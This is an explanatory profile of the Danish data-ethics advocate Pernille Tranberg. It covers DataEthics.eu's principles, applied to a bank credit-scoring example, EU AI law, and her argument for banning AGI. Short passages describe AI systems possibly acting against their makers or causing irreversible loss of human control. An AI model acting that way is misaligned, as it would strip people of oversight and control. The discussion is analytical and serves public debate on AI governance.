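# Pernille Tranberg on human-centric data ethics as a framework for AI

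## Who Pernille Tranberg is and what data ethics means

Pernille Tranberg is a Danish author, adviser and former journalist who works on how companies and governments use data about people. Tranberg co-founded the think tank DataEthics.eu in 2015 and wrote the 2016 book *Data Ethics – The New Competitive Advantage* with Gry Hasselbalch, a fellow co-founder. Both the think tank and the book are based on the idea that data should benefit the people it describes before it benefits companies and institutions. Tranberg has applied that idea to artificial intelligence, and has argued that building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, should be illegal.

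### Career and public roles

Tranberg came to data from newspapers and consumer journalism. According to the biography in DataEthics.eu's *Pernille Tranberg*, she took a master's degree in journalism at Columbia University in 1995 and worked as a technology and investigative reporter at the daily Politiken from 1996 to 2005. She then edited Tænk, a small Danish counterpart to Consumer Reports, until 2009. After four years at the publisher Berlingske Media and a journalism fellowship, she spent 2014 and 2015 as a special consultant to the Danish Business Authority. Her 2012 book with Steffan Heuer, *Fake It*, is about "digital self-defence", or what people can do to keep companies from profiling them. Her time at the consumer magazine probably influenced her later work, which is often written for a customer who can compare products and decide not to buy.

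DataEthics.eu names three founders: Tranberg, who handles advocacy and communications; Hasselbalch, who directs its research; and the lawyer Birgitte Kofod Olsen, who chairs it. Boye's *Expert of the month* dates the founding to 2015, and DataEthics.eu's *Data Ethics* page places it during the writing of the book. Privacy Conference 2018's *Pernille Tranberg* page also lists Catrine Søndergaard Byrne as a founder, but DataEthics.eu records that Byrne joined in 2017. The division of labour matters because the think tank publishes several authors whose views are not interchangeable.

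Tranberg's main government role came next, as a member of the Danish government's expert group on big tech. The business ministry appointed her for 2022 to 2024, according to PublicSpaces' *Pernille Tranberg*. Copenhagen Business School's *CBS Professor heads expert group to support Government's handling of tech giants* (2022) reported in January that the government had set up the group and made Professor Mikkel Flyverbom its chairman. The group's first report, *Democratic Control over Big Tech Business Models* (2023), covered limits on data harvesting and on the mechanisms that keep users on a platform. Its third, from December 2024, covered the underlying infrastructure. In a covering letter, digitalisation minister Caroline Stage told a parliamentary committee that the third report concluded the group's work.

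That third report is about digital sovereignty, the ability of a country or region to run its digital systems without depending on foreign companies. A member of the group summarised its seven principles in DataEthics.eu's *The Concrete Advice We Gave The Government on Big Tech*. Under these principles, nobody should need a tech giant's service to get information or take part in democratic life, and the public sector should choose alternatives for cloud services and AI systems. The practical suggestions were modest. Three pilot municipalities would switch systems with state support, and schools in three municipalities would try tools that the tech giants do not own. The same member had wanted a social network on a Danish server, but the report included only a vague line about media support. Tranberg's later biography for the MyData conference also lists advice on digital sovereignty, but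 does not name who received it.

### A definition that starts from the law

DataEthics.eu's *Data Ethics Principles* define data ethics as the responsible and sustainable use of data, with solutions "benefitting first and foremost humans". Almost any company would accept that definition, but it is somewhat more demanding because data ethics also means going beyond legal compliance. Three legal instruments form the minimum: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data; the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights; and the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is a separate and larger body than the EU.

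A company has to establish that its use of data is lawful before anyone can recommend it on ethical grounds, and a good purpose doesn't excuse an unlawful use. In *Data Ethics*, Hasselbalch and Tranberg (2016) propose that a company also ask whether its people would accept the practice as consumers, and whether they would want their children to grow up with it. Some airlines and car rental firms set prices using what they learn about a customer from cookies, the small tracking files in a browser. Hasselbalch and Tranberg place such practices in a legal and ethical grey area. Even if a company's lawyers approved such pricing, its executives might resent paying more because a website recognised them.

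Anchoring ethics in law also answers the charge of "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to cover dubious practices or distract from legal duties. Hasselbalch, writing in DataEthics.eu's *What is Data Ethics?* (2020), denied any ambition to surpass existing legal thinking and placed the think tank's version firmly within fundamental rights and the GDPR. But if lawmakers weaken the GDPR, they also lower part of the minimum standard for data ethics. The European Policy Centre's *The EU has let US tech giants run riot* objects to plans to weaken the regulation.

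A more immediate question is why a company would do more than the law requires, when regulators can punish it only for breaking the law.

### The business case, and the companies that do not fit it

In 2016, Hasselbalch and Tranberg argued that companies would have a financial reason to adopt data ethics, as they had with environmentalism. Two decades earlier, they write, many companies had not taken being green very seriously. Then investors demanded it, laws required it and a market grew up around it. They expected data ethics to develop the same way, "just much faster".

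Hasselbalch and Tranberg begin their argument with distrust, citing a 2014 survey by CIGI and Ipsos in which 74% of respondents worried about private companies monitoring them online and reselling their data. In a 2015 Eurobarometer survey of 28,000 Europeans, 67% were concerned about their lack of control.

Distrustful people block advertisements, hide their location and lie about themselves. In one British survey, up to 60% of users had deliberately entered false personal details. This behaviour hurts a company that depends on profiles, because the profiles are wrong and people don't see the advertisements. In a survey of 8,000 consumers in five countries, 80% said they would give data only to companies they believed they could trust. A company that explains what data it collects, and does not sell it on, should therefore end up with more willing customers than its rivals.

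Each step is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from polls, and people's answers depend on how the question is worded. Four in ten Europeans accepted companies using their online behaviour to tailor advertisements and content. When a Danish survey described the tracking more specifically, only 10% approved of offers that followed them from other websites.

A 2007 experiment by Janice Tsai, Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues is better evidence. Participants used a special search engine to buy batteries or sex toys with their credit cards. When the results listed only the shops, they bought the cheapest product and ignored the privacy policies. When the results also showed clearly how well each shop protected privacy, they paid about 5% more on average to buy from the most protective shops. So people will pay a little for privacy if they are shown the comparison when they buy, but a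 company that profits from tracking has little reason to show it.

Hasselbalch and Tranberg also report a finding that weakens their own argument. In a 2015 University of Pennsylvania survey, nine in ten Americans did not think that giving up their data in exchange for a digital service was a fair deal. Yet the people who knew most about what happened to their data were more likely to trade it for a discount. The researchers attributed this to resignation, since people who think they have already lost control of their data see no point in fighting for it. If that is right, distrust can grow for years without leading customers to switch services.

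Hasselbalch and Tranberg themselves counted Google and Facebook among the most lucrative online companies in the world. Facebook's early rise is an awkward case. By their account, it drew users partly because profiles were visible only inside the network, while anyone could see a Myspace page. In a sense, Facebook won on privacy, but it was privacy from strangers, parents and employers, which a company can offer users while collecting all of their data itself.

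Hasselbalch and Tranberg addressed this problem in *The Free Space for Data Monopolies in Europe is shrinking* (2016). Norway's Nettby had over 800,000 users and closed in 2010. The Dutch network Hyves peaked at over 10 million and closed in 2013. Denmark's Arto lasted until 2016, when it was nearly deserted. They grant that the American companies succeeded partly because they were more innovative and adapted faster, but they put more weight on weak enforcement. Norwegian schools blocked Nettby but never Facebook. They also argue that several European countries would never have let a domestic company rely on the kind of consent Facebook used. They want data protection law enforced equally against European and foreign companies, and backed by competition and consumer law. Tranberg later repeated the demand in a slide presentation, where enforcing the GDPR and antitrust law topped a list of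 tasks for governments.

This reply has some force for the present-day giants. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation principle, a company that collects data for one purpose cannot automatically use it for an unrelated one. According to the European Policy Centre's article, Meta, Facebook's owner, breaches that rule by moving data freely between its services. The article predicts that enforcing this principle alone would effectively break up every giant US tech firm, a bold claim that nobody has tested yet.

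The reply is weaker for Nettby. A social network becomes more useful to each member as more of their friends join, so a large foreign rival could have drawn away Nettby's users even under perfect enforcement. Nettby was also not clearly strong on privacy, since users could read the messages in one another's guestbooks.

The reply also changes the original argument. If ethical companies win only once the state restrains their competitors, their competitive advantage depends on law, and customers alone will not produce it. Hasselbalch and Tranberg partly concede this in the book, where they divide responsibility between regulators, businesses and individuals. In 2024 the expert group gave the state a larger role, recommending that public money and public purchasing be used to create alternatives, eight years after the book forecast a market for them.

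### Where "human-centric" comes from

The idea that people come before companies and institutions is older than the debate about AI. In *A human centric approach to AI*, Hasselbalch traces it to the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's bioethics treaty from the 1990s. Article 2 puts the interests of the human being above "the sole interests of society or science", so a doctor may not sacrifice a patient merely because an experiment would be useful.

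DataEthics.eu's version keeps the structure but changes the competing interests, so that human interests always prevail over institutional and commercial ones. It is arguably also stricter, because "always" leaves very little room for weighing other interests, whereas the word "sole" in the convention allows society's interests to be weighed to some extent alongside other considerations.

The phrase entered EU policy on AI through the 2019 ethics guidelines, written by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission's *Gry Hasselbalch* page confirms that Hasselbalch sat on that group from 2018 to 2020. Tranberg was not a member and did not write the guidelines, but they share ideas with her work. Hasselbalch remarks that people presented ethics as a competitive advantage for Europe from the start, much as she and Tranberg had argued in 2016, though she does not claim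 that their book was the cause.

In Hasselbalch's account of the negotiations, members disagreed over how to balance the opportunities of AI against its risks, and she argued that every opportunity is also an ethical problem to solve. She considered it an achievement that all sides agreed to put the human being at the centre. She also insisted that ethics does not replace law, and that autonomous weapons and the mass scoring of citizens require unambiguous regulation.

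Agreement may have been easier because the term "human-centric" was vague. Hasselbalch and Carolina Aguerre later wrote a report to define it, and DataEthics.eu concedes in its introduction to the report that the approach still lacks a firm definition, although AI frameworks worldwide invoke it. The meaning is reasonably clear in DataEthics.eu's own principles, which put human interests ahead of commercial and institutional interests in the design and use of technology.

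### Alignment and catastrophic risk

Alignment, a central term in AI safety, is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and values its designers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train modern systems on examples and feedback rather than writing the goals in line by line, so a system may learn something that only resembles what they wanted.

The catastrophic-risk framing is the view that AI safety should mainly prevent disasters on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. People who hold this view worry, for example, that someone will use AI to build a biological weapon, or that an AI system more capable than its makers will act against them in ways they cannot reverse.

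## What the five principles require of an AI system

Most of the harms that data ethics addresses are smaller and more common than these, such as software wrongly refusing someone a loan. Such a refusal is an automated decision, one that software makes wholly or largely by itself. DataEthics.eu judges such systems by five principles, which are the organisation's and not Tranberg's alone: the human being at the centre, individual data control, transparency, accountability and equality.

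A short questionnaire accompanies the five principles. DataEthics.eu's longer *Questionnaire for Data Ethics Impact Assessment* repeats it and adds questions on matters such as surveillance, job losses and effects on society. Neither has a scoring system or a pass mark. DataEthics.eu suggests that organisations discuss the questions and use the discussion to write their own guidelines.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a model it built in-house and lends to anyone who scores at least 60. One applicant scores 58 after the model deducts 5 points for their postcode, using figures on neighbourhood defaults that the bank bought from a data broker. Without that deduction, the applicant would have scored 63 and received the loan. No employee reviews the refusals.

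### The human being at the centre

Under the first principle, human interests come before institutional and commercial ones, and people should have "the primary benefit of data processing". DataEthics.eu adds that people have "a higher status than machines" because people are unique and have empathy, self-determination, unpredictability, intuition and creativity.

Self-determination is a better reason than creativity or unpredictability. Software can also display those two abilities, and a person with little of either does not rank below a machine. DataEthics.eu's *DataEthics Principles to Safeguard The Autonomy of Humans* also relies on self-determination, quoting a definition of autonomy as people's capacity to set their own rules and choose their own goals. A loan applicant has plans that a refusal can wreck, while a credit model has none. In practice, though, the applicant's interests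 compete with those of the bank that owns the model, so the status of machines hardly matters.

The questions for this principle are whether an organisation treats data as borrowed from users, puts their rights before commercial interests, lets them benefit first and builds in privacy from the start. The bank would struggle with the question of who benefits. It gains from making fewer bad loans. An applicant can also gain from being refused a loan they couldn't afford to repay, but the postcode deduction is based on whether neighbours repaid their loans.

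It is unclear how strictly the bank should read this. According to DataEthics.eu's *FAQ*, an ethical profile is always for the benefit of the individual. Read literally, this would rule out almost any credit check that ends in an unwelcome refusal. The entry on earning money is more workable because it allows companies to profit from data as long as financial interests never override rights such as privacy, self-determination and freedom from discrimination. On that reading, the bank may protect itself against bad loans, but it has to justify the 5 points.

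The FAQ recommends keeping AI under human control and reproduces eight principles for safe AI by Lars Kai Hansen, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark. One is that a system should understand its own uncertainty and be able to refuse to act. That would help this applicant. If the model's margin of error is larger than two points, the bank has little reason to treat 58 and 60 differently, and the software could pass borderline cases to an employee. Oddly, neither questionnaire has a question on whether a person can review or overturn a decision.

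### Individual data control

The second principle gives the individual "the primary control over the usage of their data", including the context in which others use it. For an AI system, this means processing data on the user's device where possible, and otherwise in a form that does not identify anyone. Other questions cover whether the organisation predicts individual behaviour or only patterns, and whether users can "influence and determine the values, rules and input" behind their profiles.

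The bank fails that last question as written, as any lender would, because lenders can't let applicants choose the cut-off. Letting applicants influence the input is more realistic. The FAQ gives the example of an insurer that lets customers comment on the conclusions it has drawn about them. The bank could likewise let the applicant add ten years of rent payments to the file.

DataEthics.eu accepts some predictions about individuals, such as in personalised medicine, if people can see what is going on and can object or decline. Being able to decline is little use to a loan applicant, who probably won't get the loan without being scored.

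A common objection is that individual control does little about harms to groups. Even if the applicant inspected and corrected everything the bank holds about them, the next applicant from the same street would still lose 5 points for the postcode. The broker's figures may also be anonymous totals that no single resident has any claim to. DataEthics.eu's FAQ treats the sale of fully anonymous patterns about groups as ethically acceptable, so the data that lost this applicant the loan could pass that test.

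DataEthics.eu has two possible replies. Its 2021 book on "data democracy", which it presents as a route to a fair and equal society, looks at intermediaries that help people control their data instead of leaving control to the state or big companies. The broker would have less to sell only if a great many residents withheld their records, and a bank that knows less about a neighbourhood may lend there more cautiously.

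The better reply is that the equality principle covers groups, and that the longer questionnaire includes a question about people whom a system affects indirectly. But this reply largely concedes the objection, because the protection then comes from the bank examining its own effects on a group, not from the applicant's control over data. Mantelero (2018) starts from the collective side of data protection and proposes an assessment that combines a self-assessment questionnaire with an expert committee. A committee could take up the case of the whole street, which no single applicant can do.

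### Transparency

The third principle is that "data processing activities and automated decisions must make sense for the individual". People should also understand the purpose of the processing, whose interests it serves and what risks it carries. The main question for AI is whether the organisation can explain its algorithms, meaning "the criteria and parameters". The FAQ lists credit ratings, insurance premiums and social benefits as cases where this applies. Other questions cover the country where the data is stored, the use of personal data to influence behaviour, and whether the software is open source.

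The bank can explain its decision well because its model is a list of factors with points attached. It can give the applicant the score, the cut-off, the 5 points and the origin of the neighbourhood figures. The applicant may not like the explanation, since they can't change their postcode without moving, but they can understand the decision.

Large models are much harder to explain in this way. A large language model has billions of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. No single parameter stands for income or postcode, so a bank could not explain a decision by listing them all. Even the companies that build these models cannot fully explain them.

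One reply is that a decision can be explained without looking inside the model. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that handing over a complex formula does not explain a decision. The court said it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A bank can test this with any model by changing only the postcode on a credit application and running it again.

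This test works well for a points system. With a language model that reads a whole application, the bank would have to vary far more details, and the model might still infer the neighbourhood from a school or an employer. The test also shows only that the postcode mattered, not why. So for decisions such as loans, where a short list of factors can be enough, the transparency principle is a good reason to use one.

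### Accountability

DataEthics.eu defines accountability as an organisation's "reflective, reasonable and systematic use and protection of personal data", and extends it to subcontractors and partners. The accountability questions cover who is responsible for data ethics, how the organisation enforces its own guidelines, whether it sells data or adds data from outside, and whether an independent third party can audit the processing.

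When asked about outside data, the bank has to admit that it bought the neighbourhood figures and that the applicant had no part in this. An auditor could examine the bank's model, but if the broker keeps its methods secret, nobody outside can check whether the figures that decided this case are accurate or up to date.

The bank also assesses its own answers, and it could answer every question badly without changing anything, because the questionnaire is voluntary and carries no penalty. The FAQ partly acknowledges these weaknesses. It compares data ethics with child labour and the environment, where customers want proof that companies do what they claim, and concedes that few credible certification schemes exist.

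DataEthics.eu can reply that punishment is the law's job, since data ethics begins where legal compliance ends. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) puts the fines for breaching the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities gained the power to enforce the Act on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), but enforcement can start only in countries that have set up those authorities.

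The reply is partly right. A questionnaire can help a bank that had never thought about its postcode data, and written answers make it harder for managers to claim later that they did not know. But a questionnaire will not restrain a bank that knows about the problem and profits from it.

### Equality

The fifth principle starts from "the societal power relations that data systems sustain, reproduce or create". Organisations should take special care with people whom profiling could expose to discrimination or stigma because of their finances, social situation or health. They should also work to reduce bias in self-learning algorithms. In the FAQ's example of bias, an algorithm judged a beauty contest and chose almost all white winners because its training images were mostly of white people.

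The questions cover whether the organisation uses data to train algorithms, whether it ensures the results do not discriminate or expose people's vulnerabilities, and whether its AI benefits individuals without harming them, including financially. The longer questionnaire also covers whether the organisation uses data to consciously influence someone's future possibilities, as a bank does whenever it refuses a loan.

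The bank may not have the facts it needs to tell whether the 5 points are discriminatory. If the postcode stands in for ethnic origin, the model could disadvantage a minority even though it contains no information on ethnicity. To find out, the bank would compare its refusals across ethnic groups for applicants with similar incomes and repayment records. That requires data on ethnic origin, which the GDPR specially protects. Equality is therefore a reason to collect more data in this case, which conflicts with the principle of individual data control.

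The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, allows companies to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. This permission already applies, but the duty on providers of high-risk systems to look for bias does not take effect for credit models until December 2027. Until then, the AI Act lets the bank decide whether to check.

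If the postcode tracks poverty instead of ethnicity, the principle still applies, because DataEthics.eu names financial and social conditions. It can't require the bank to give poorer applicants the same scores as richer ones, since a lender has to consider whether people can repay. It can reasonably be read to mean that the bank should not lower applicants' scores for their neighbours' poverty as well as their own.

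### What the law requires of the bank

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A bank may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the applicant explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. It must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved.

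The applicant with 58 points can therefore insist that an employee review the case, which neither questionnaire would guarantee. DataEthics.eu is more demanding on other points, since the GDPR does not require the bank to show that the applicant benefits most from the scoring or to let an independent auditor examine its model.

The AI Act adds its own duties. Models that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk under the Act, as William Fry explains in an analysis of the European Commission's guidelines. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out the new schedule, and four sets of rules matter most for the bank.

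| AI Act rule | Meaning for the bank | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring | No unjustified treatment based on unrelated social data | 2 February 2025 |
| AI literacy | Help staff understand the AI they use, with no set level to reach | 2 February 2025, softened in July 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Explain the model's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with doubts about existing systems |
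| High-risk requirements | Risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |

The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring is relevant to the bank's use of postcodes. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that credit scoring based on relevant financial data falls outside the ban if it doesn't treat people unjustifiably or use unrelated social data. Neighbourhood default rates have some connection with lending, so 5 points for a postcode probably don't make this model a social-scoring system. The bank should still be able to demonstrate that connection.

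Article 86 looks like the most useful rule for the applicant. It lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" when someone uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights (RGPD, *Article 86*). *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social ministry, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. That date still appears to stand, since the European Parliament and Council postponed other provisions but not Article 86.

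However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so the bank can argue that Article 86 does not yet apply to anything. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* describes this lack of retroactive effect as a structural gap. Read literally, the provisions mean that the applicant cannot use Article 86 against the bank's present model, and may never be able to if the bank leaves the model as it is, though a court could read them more generously.

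Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes. A contribution published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. Article 86 would probably add most when an employee makes the final decision with the help of a score, since Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that software makes alone. For the applicant in the example, the GDPR is the stronger tool today.

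### Uptake in Denmark

In 2020 Denmark amended its Annual Accounts Act to require large companies to include a statement on data ethics in their annual reports. According to *Ethical AI in life and non-life insurance* (2024) by F&P, the trade association for Danish insurers and pension funds, the change prompted many firms to engage actively with the subject. This partly answers the complaint about missing sanctions, since these companies must now report publicly on something they could once ignore. But the law does not specify what they should conclude. The guidance described in the Agency of Digital Government's *Data Ethics in Business* explicitly avoids defining right and wrong, and companies may work from a written policy or case by case.

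The Danish FSA (2024), the financial regulator, followed with a report on data ethics in the use of AI. It contains examples of dilemmas and seven optional tools for financial companies, and the regulator stressed that it did not intend to propose new requirements. Finans Danmark, the banks' association, still had reservations about the draft. In its consultation response, *Høringssvar på god praksis for dataetik ved brug af AI*, it preferred that any further guidance build on existing European documents, including the 2019 ethics guidelines that Hasselbalch helped to write.

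All this is good evidence that data ethics has spread in Danish finance, but weaker evidence that DataEthics.eu's version has. F&P, for example, developed its principles from its own earlier work. It is also unclear how far the policies reach inside companies. In a survey reported in *Data ethics in the financial sector*, from the finance workers' union Finansforbundet, 56% of respondents did not know whether their workplace had a policy on the use of employee data, and 80% knew little or nothing about which data their employer used and why. The survey covered data about staff, so it does not show how banks treat loan applicants. But applicants are unlikely to be better informed, since they see much less of a bank's inner workings than its employees do.

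## Tranberg's case against building artificial general intelligence

A bank can check a credit model against the five principles because the model does only one job. A chatbot is harder to check because it will attempt almost anything a user types, so its maker can't list the uses in advance. In DataEthics.eu's *How Should A Data Democracy React on Generative AI* (April 2023), Tranberg wrote that none of the big AI companies was acting with data ethics in mind. Six months later she wanted the law to forbid artificial general intelligence, which several of them were trying to build.

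### Criticism of generative AI

In April 2023, Tranberg objected largely to the haste with which companies were releasing generative AI, which produces text, images or sound from patterns in its training data. She argued that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its lead investor Microsoft had started a race for profit, and that competitors were now releasing products they had previously held back. In her view, the public had become "lab rats" who hand over personal data and help to train the models for free. She held that a company shouldn't release a product when it has no idea how it will affect people and society.

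Tranberg listed eight risks, including false information, privacy violations and voice scams. AGI was last on the list, and she did not discuss it further. She supported the open letter calling for a six-month pause in the largest AI experiments, but suggested that the pause should last until proper regulation was in place.

Tranberg also objects to chatbots that seem human. People easily treat a machine as a person when it writes like one, and some have fallen in love with chatbots or trusted them too much. Fluent language can also hide mistakes. In DataEthics.eu's *Chatbots Are Hallucinating* (2025), she reported a test in which the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity a hundred questions about the news. It found significant problems in 51% of the answers, and 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles differed from the original or did not appear in it. The test covered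 products from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to current ones.

She was especially critical of OpenAI for allowing its chatbot in Snapchat, an app that many children use. In late 2025, several writers in DataEthics.eu's *Call Out* made a similar complaint about schools. A father in Helsingør had found Google's Gemini on his children's school computers, where pupils from the age of six could use it without instruction. The writers feared that children would skip the effort of learning to write. They also argued that companies make chatbots human-like so that people will use them for longer.

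That last claim is hard to check, since a model trained on human writing will sound fairly human anyway. But somebody decided to make the chatbot available to six-year-olds by default. Norway, by contrast, generally bars pupils in grades 1 to 7 from using AI under rules that took effect in August 2026, according to The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools*. The prime minister said the reason was that children must learn to read, write and do maths.

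Tranberg has also looked for a response from consumers. Her DataEthics.eu column *Human-made Content Could Be The New Hype* (2024) starts from a book by the Danish author Jakob Martin Strid, which carries a note that he made everything by hand and used no AI. She expected human-made work to gain value as AI content spread, and thought it might get its own label, as organic food has. This repeats the 2016 business case that customers will choose something better once they can recognise it. However, such a label would be harder to verify than an organic one, because inspectors can visit a farm but can rarely tell from a finished text how its author wrote it.

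### Open source and dependence on US firms

By late 2025 Tranberg was also asking who owns the technology. Her notice for DataEthics.eu's *Public Lecture* (2025) describes Denmark's dependence on US tech giants as a challenge to transparency, equality and autonomy. Her remedy is open-source software, which anyone can inspect, change and reuse. In the podcast series *Open Source Democracy*, Tranberg (2025) criticises "openwashing", where a company markets a model as open source but keeps its training data secret. Her example is Meta's Llama, which is only "open weight", meaning developers can download the finished parameters but can't see what went into them.

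In *Why Open Source-Based Chatbots Are Europe's Future*, Tranberg (2026) describes asking five chatbots about herself at a workshop in Copenhagen. She preferred the answers from China's DeepSeek and from Apertus, a model by ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. One question proves very little, and Tranberg grants that it is hard to say whether open or closed models are better. Her main argument is about accountability, since the makers of Apertus publish their training code, data preparation scripts and intermediate versions, and outsiders can examine how they built it. This partly meets DataEthics.eu's call for transparency, although users still can't learn from the published material why the model gave a particular answer.

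Switching to European suppliers is realistic for some products. *Digital suverænitet*, a report from Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, finds real European alternatives for cloud services and software, including AI, but fewer for devices, servers and networks. A Danish municipality could therefore replace its chatbot more easily than the hardware it runs on.

The EU also wants technological independence, but for partly different reasons. In June 2026 the Commission published *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, notes that most of the proposals aim at strategic autonomy and industrial capacity and give less attention to the governance of critical systems. Tranberg wants independence for the sake of democracy, and if Europe pursues it mainly for economic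 power, it might join the race she objects to.

### The October 2023 argument

Tranberg made her case for a ban in a short column for the Danish magazine Prosabladet, which also appeared in English as DataEthics.eu's *Big AI Tech Wants To Disrupt Humanity* (2023). Its reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. AGI would be able to do every task a person can do and produce new scientific knowledge, so it could outmanoeuvre people.
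2. OpenAI and at least seven other large companies are working towards it for profit, whatever it does to society and democracy.
3. They do this "without any adults looking over their shoulders".
4. Regulation will not stop them in time. The EU is slow, and had only begun to enforce the GDPR in earnest after almost six years. The US tends to settle for voluntary self-regulation because it fears losing the race to China.
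5. There is a better course, which is to build systems with clear limits and a clear purpose.

She concludes: "It should be illegal to work to build AGI."

Tranberg's figures come from Ian Hogarth, an AI investor and British government adviser whom she quotes from the Financial Times. According to Hogarth, DeepMind was the only AGI start-up in 2012 and had $23 million in funding. In 2023, at least eight organisations could together raise $20 billion, about 870 times as much in total, or 109 times as much per organisation. In Tranberg's summary of Hogarth's 2023 figures, 2% of DeepMind's employees and 7% of OpenAI's worked on making AI responsible, and the rest worked on making it more capable. The rest cannot all have worked on capability, since any large company also employs lawyers and accountants, but the imbalance is still striking.

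The fifth premise comes from Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics specialist and former Google employee, who called trying to build AGI "an inherently unsafe practice" and recommended "well-delineated, well-defined systems" instead. Nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, whereas a bank can test a credit model because its purpose is known.

Tranberg's argument also relies on an unstated premise, that it is wrong for companies to expose everyone to a danger like this for their own gain. Anyone who puts human interests before commercial ones will probably accept it.

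Even so, two of her premises support a ban only weakly. If the problem is that nobody supervises the companies, the obvious remedy is to supervise them, not to ban the technology. And if Europe enforces its laws slowly and the US prefers voluntary rules, a ban would suffer from the same weaknesses. Tranberg could reply that a flat prohibition is simpler to enforce than the GDPR, under which the legality of using data often depends on the purpose, but this is true only if inspectors can recognise artificial general intelligence.

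The ban depends mostly on Gebru's claim, because supervision can't make an inherently unsafe practice safe. But the claim may be too broad, since Gebru's advice also seems to count against today's chatbots, which already do so many things that nobody can test them completely. Well-defined systems can also do harm, as the bank's postcode deduction shows.

### Altman's dismissal

Tranberg returned to the subject in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later. OpenAI was then a non-profit whose board controlled a commercial subsidiary. Her account in DataEthics.eu's *OpenAI's Original Board of Directors Tried to do Humanity a Favor* (2023) centres on Helen Toner, a board member. Toner had co-written a research paper that argued the launch of ChatGPT set off a race to the bottom and rated the approach of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic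 more highly. Altman then tried to remove Toner from the board.

After the dismissal, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 90% of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He did, and Toner lost her board seat. Tranberg thought the board had handled the dismissal badly but admired Toner for doing her duty. She answered "a resounding no" to the question of whether a company can work towards AGI and serve humanity at the same time.

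The episode is good evidence for the narrower conclusion that a non-profit board can't restrain a company when the staff and the main investor both want to carry on. A public regulator would have had powers that the board lacked, and employees can't get rid of a regulator by threatening to resign. It is also unclear how far safety motivated the dismissal, since the board's public explanation was that Altman had not been honest with it.

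Tranberg also goes further than Toner, whom she defends. Toner sat on the board of an organisation whose mission was to make AGI benefit everyone. The paper praised a competitor for building AI more carefully, but a ban on AGI would apply to careful developers too.

### Whether a law could define AGI

Engineers need to know what a criminal law forbids. Tranberg's October definition would be easy to evade, because a system that lacks a single human skill can't perform "any task" a human can. The definition also covers physical tasks, or at least does not exclude them. In DataEthics.eu's *The Quest for AGI Continues Despite Dire Warnings From Experts* (2023), Thomas Telving lists several proposed tests for AGI, including one in which a system has to pass university courses and another in which a robot has to assemble IKEA furniture from the instructions. Software without a body could pass the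 first but could not attempt the second. Telving also quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition would be harder to evade, but a court would still have to decide what counts as "most".

Tranberg's columns make the problem worse by conflating three ideas. In November Tranberg follows Hogarth in treating AGI as another name for superintelligence, and explains the singularity as the merging of man and machine. AGI would match people in all areas, while superintelligence would far outperform them. The singularity usually means a point after which technology advances too fast for people to predict or control. Merging people with machines is a separate idea, and a company could build AGI without implanting anything in anyone. Tranberg's slides seem to use "singularity" to mean this merging, since "No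 to singularity" comes after images of implanted chips and Elon Musk's company Neuralink.

Tranberg was not alone in merging AGI and superintelligence. Telving notes that people often do so in public debate. Researchers usually separate them, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats superintelligence as a further stage. A legal ban on AGI would apply earlier than the ban on superintelligence alone that the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for.

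Lawmakers might do better to draw the line at autonomy, as *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) does, and judge a system by how far it acts without people rather than by how many subjects it masters. *The AI Hype In a New Guise*, an unsigned 2025 article from DataEthics.eu, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in support of a similar distinction. Bengio warns that unchecked AI agents could lead to an irreversible loss of human control, and proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. Such a system could know as much as any AGI, so Tranberg's wording might forbid the option Bengio regards as safe.

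### Motives, benefits and rivals

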